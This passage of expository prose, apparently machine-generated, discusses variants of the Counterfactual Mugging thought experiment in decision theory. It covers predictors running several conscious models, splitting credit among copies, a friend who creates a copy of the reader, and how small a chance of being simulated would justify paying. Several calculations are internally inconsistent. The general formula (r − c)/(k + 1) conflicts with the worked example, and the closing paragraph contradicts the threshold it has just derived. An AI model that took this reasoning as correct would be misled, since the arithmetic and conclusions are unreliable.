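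The number of models causes more trouble. Another commenter imagined a predictor that asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads. Being a payer is plainly a bad policy at these stakes, because it loses an average of 50 cents per offer. But suppose the predictor runs two models on heads instead of one. If you are equally likely to be any of the three people who might hear "tails", you have a two-thirds chance of being a model, and paying appears to be worth

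⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33.

An agent that reasons this way pays every time and steadily loses money. The payoffs are the same in the second model, so using it shouldn't make a bad bet good.

The defender accepted that he had to avoid counting the same reward twice. If both models must pay before the real person gets $100, each should take credit for only half of it. Paying is then worth ⅔ × $50 − ⅓ × $101, or about −$0.33, and the agent refuses. In general, with k models that share the credit equally, paying is worth

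(r − c)/(k + 1),

which is positive whenever the reward is larger than the payment. The number of models no longer affects whether you should pay.

This repair gives the right answers, but we know they are right because they agree with the average results of each policy. The argument was supposed to give a refuser a separate reason to pay. If its way of counting has to be adjusted to match the policy calculation, a refuser who doubts that calculation may not see why the adjustment is correct.

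In a further variation, the predictor works without a conscious model of you, but your friend Bill promises that if the coin lands heads, he will create a copy of you and give it the experience of hearing "tails". Bill has no money and no influence on the predictor. The defender said he would refuse to pay, since paying would lose money if he was real and earn nothing if he was Bill's copy. At Nesov's stakes, the expected value of paying is then −$50.

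The commenter who invented Bill disagreed. If you are Bill's copy, the coin landed heads, and your decision to pay is excellent evidence that the predictor foresaw payment and gave the real you $10,000. An evidential decision theorist who cares about the original should therefore pay, even though Bill's copy has no effect on the reward. If that is right, the predictor's method matters only because it affects whether you can be sure how the coin landed, and anything else that left you equally unsure would support paying equally well.

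*Counterfactual Mugging* doesn't require the predictor to create anyone. An objector in the simulation discussion argued that it is strange to pay one predictor and refuse another because they work differently inside, if both are equally accurate and offer the same payoffs. The defender thought this difference was a good reason, since one method might have created you and the other couldn't have.

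Someone who really was unsure about the method would need very little doubt to justify paying. Let m be the chance that the predictor runs one conscious model whenever the coin lands heads. The case in which you are a model then has a weight of ½m, and the case in which you are real has a weight of ½. If you care about your original as much as yourself, paying is better when

½m × $10,000 > ½ × $100,

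or when m is above 1%. In real life, anyone who met a being with these powers might reasonably put the chance that high. But m can be above zero only if the predictor might deceive a model about the coin, so on Nesov's terms you are the real person and paying costs you $100.
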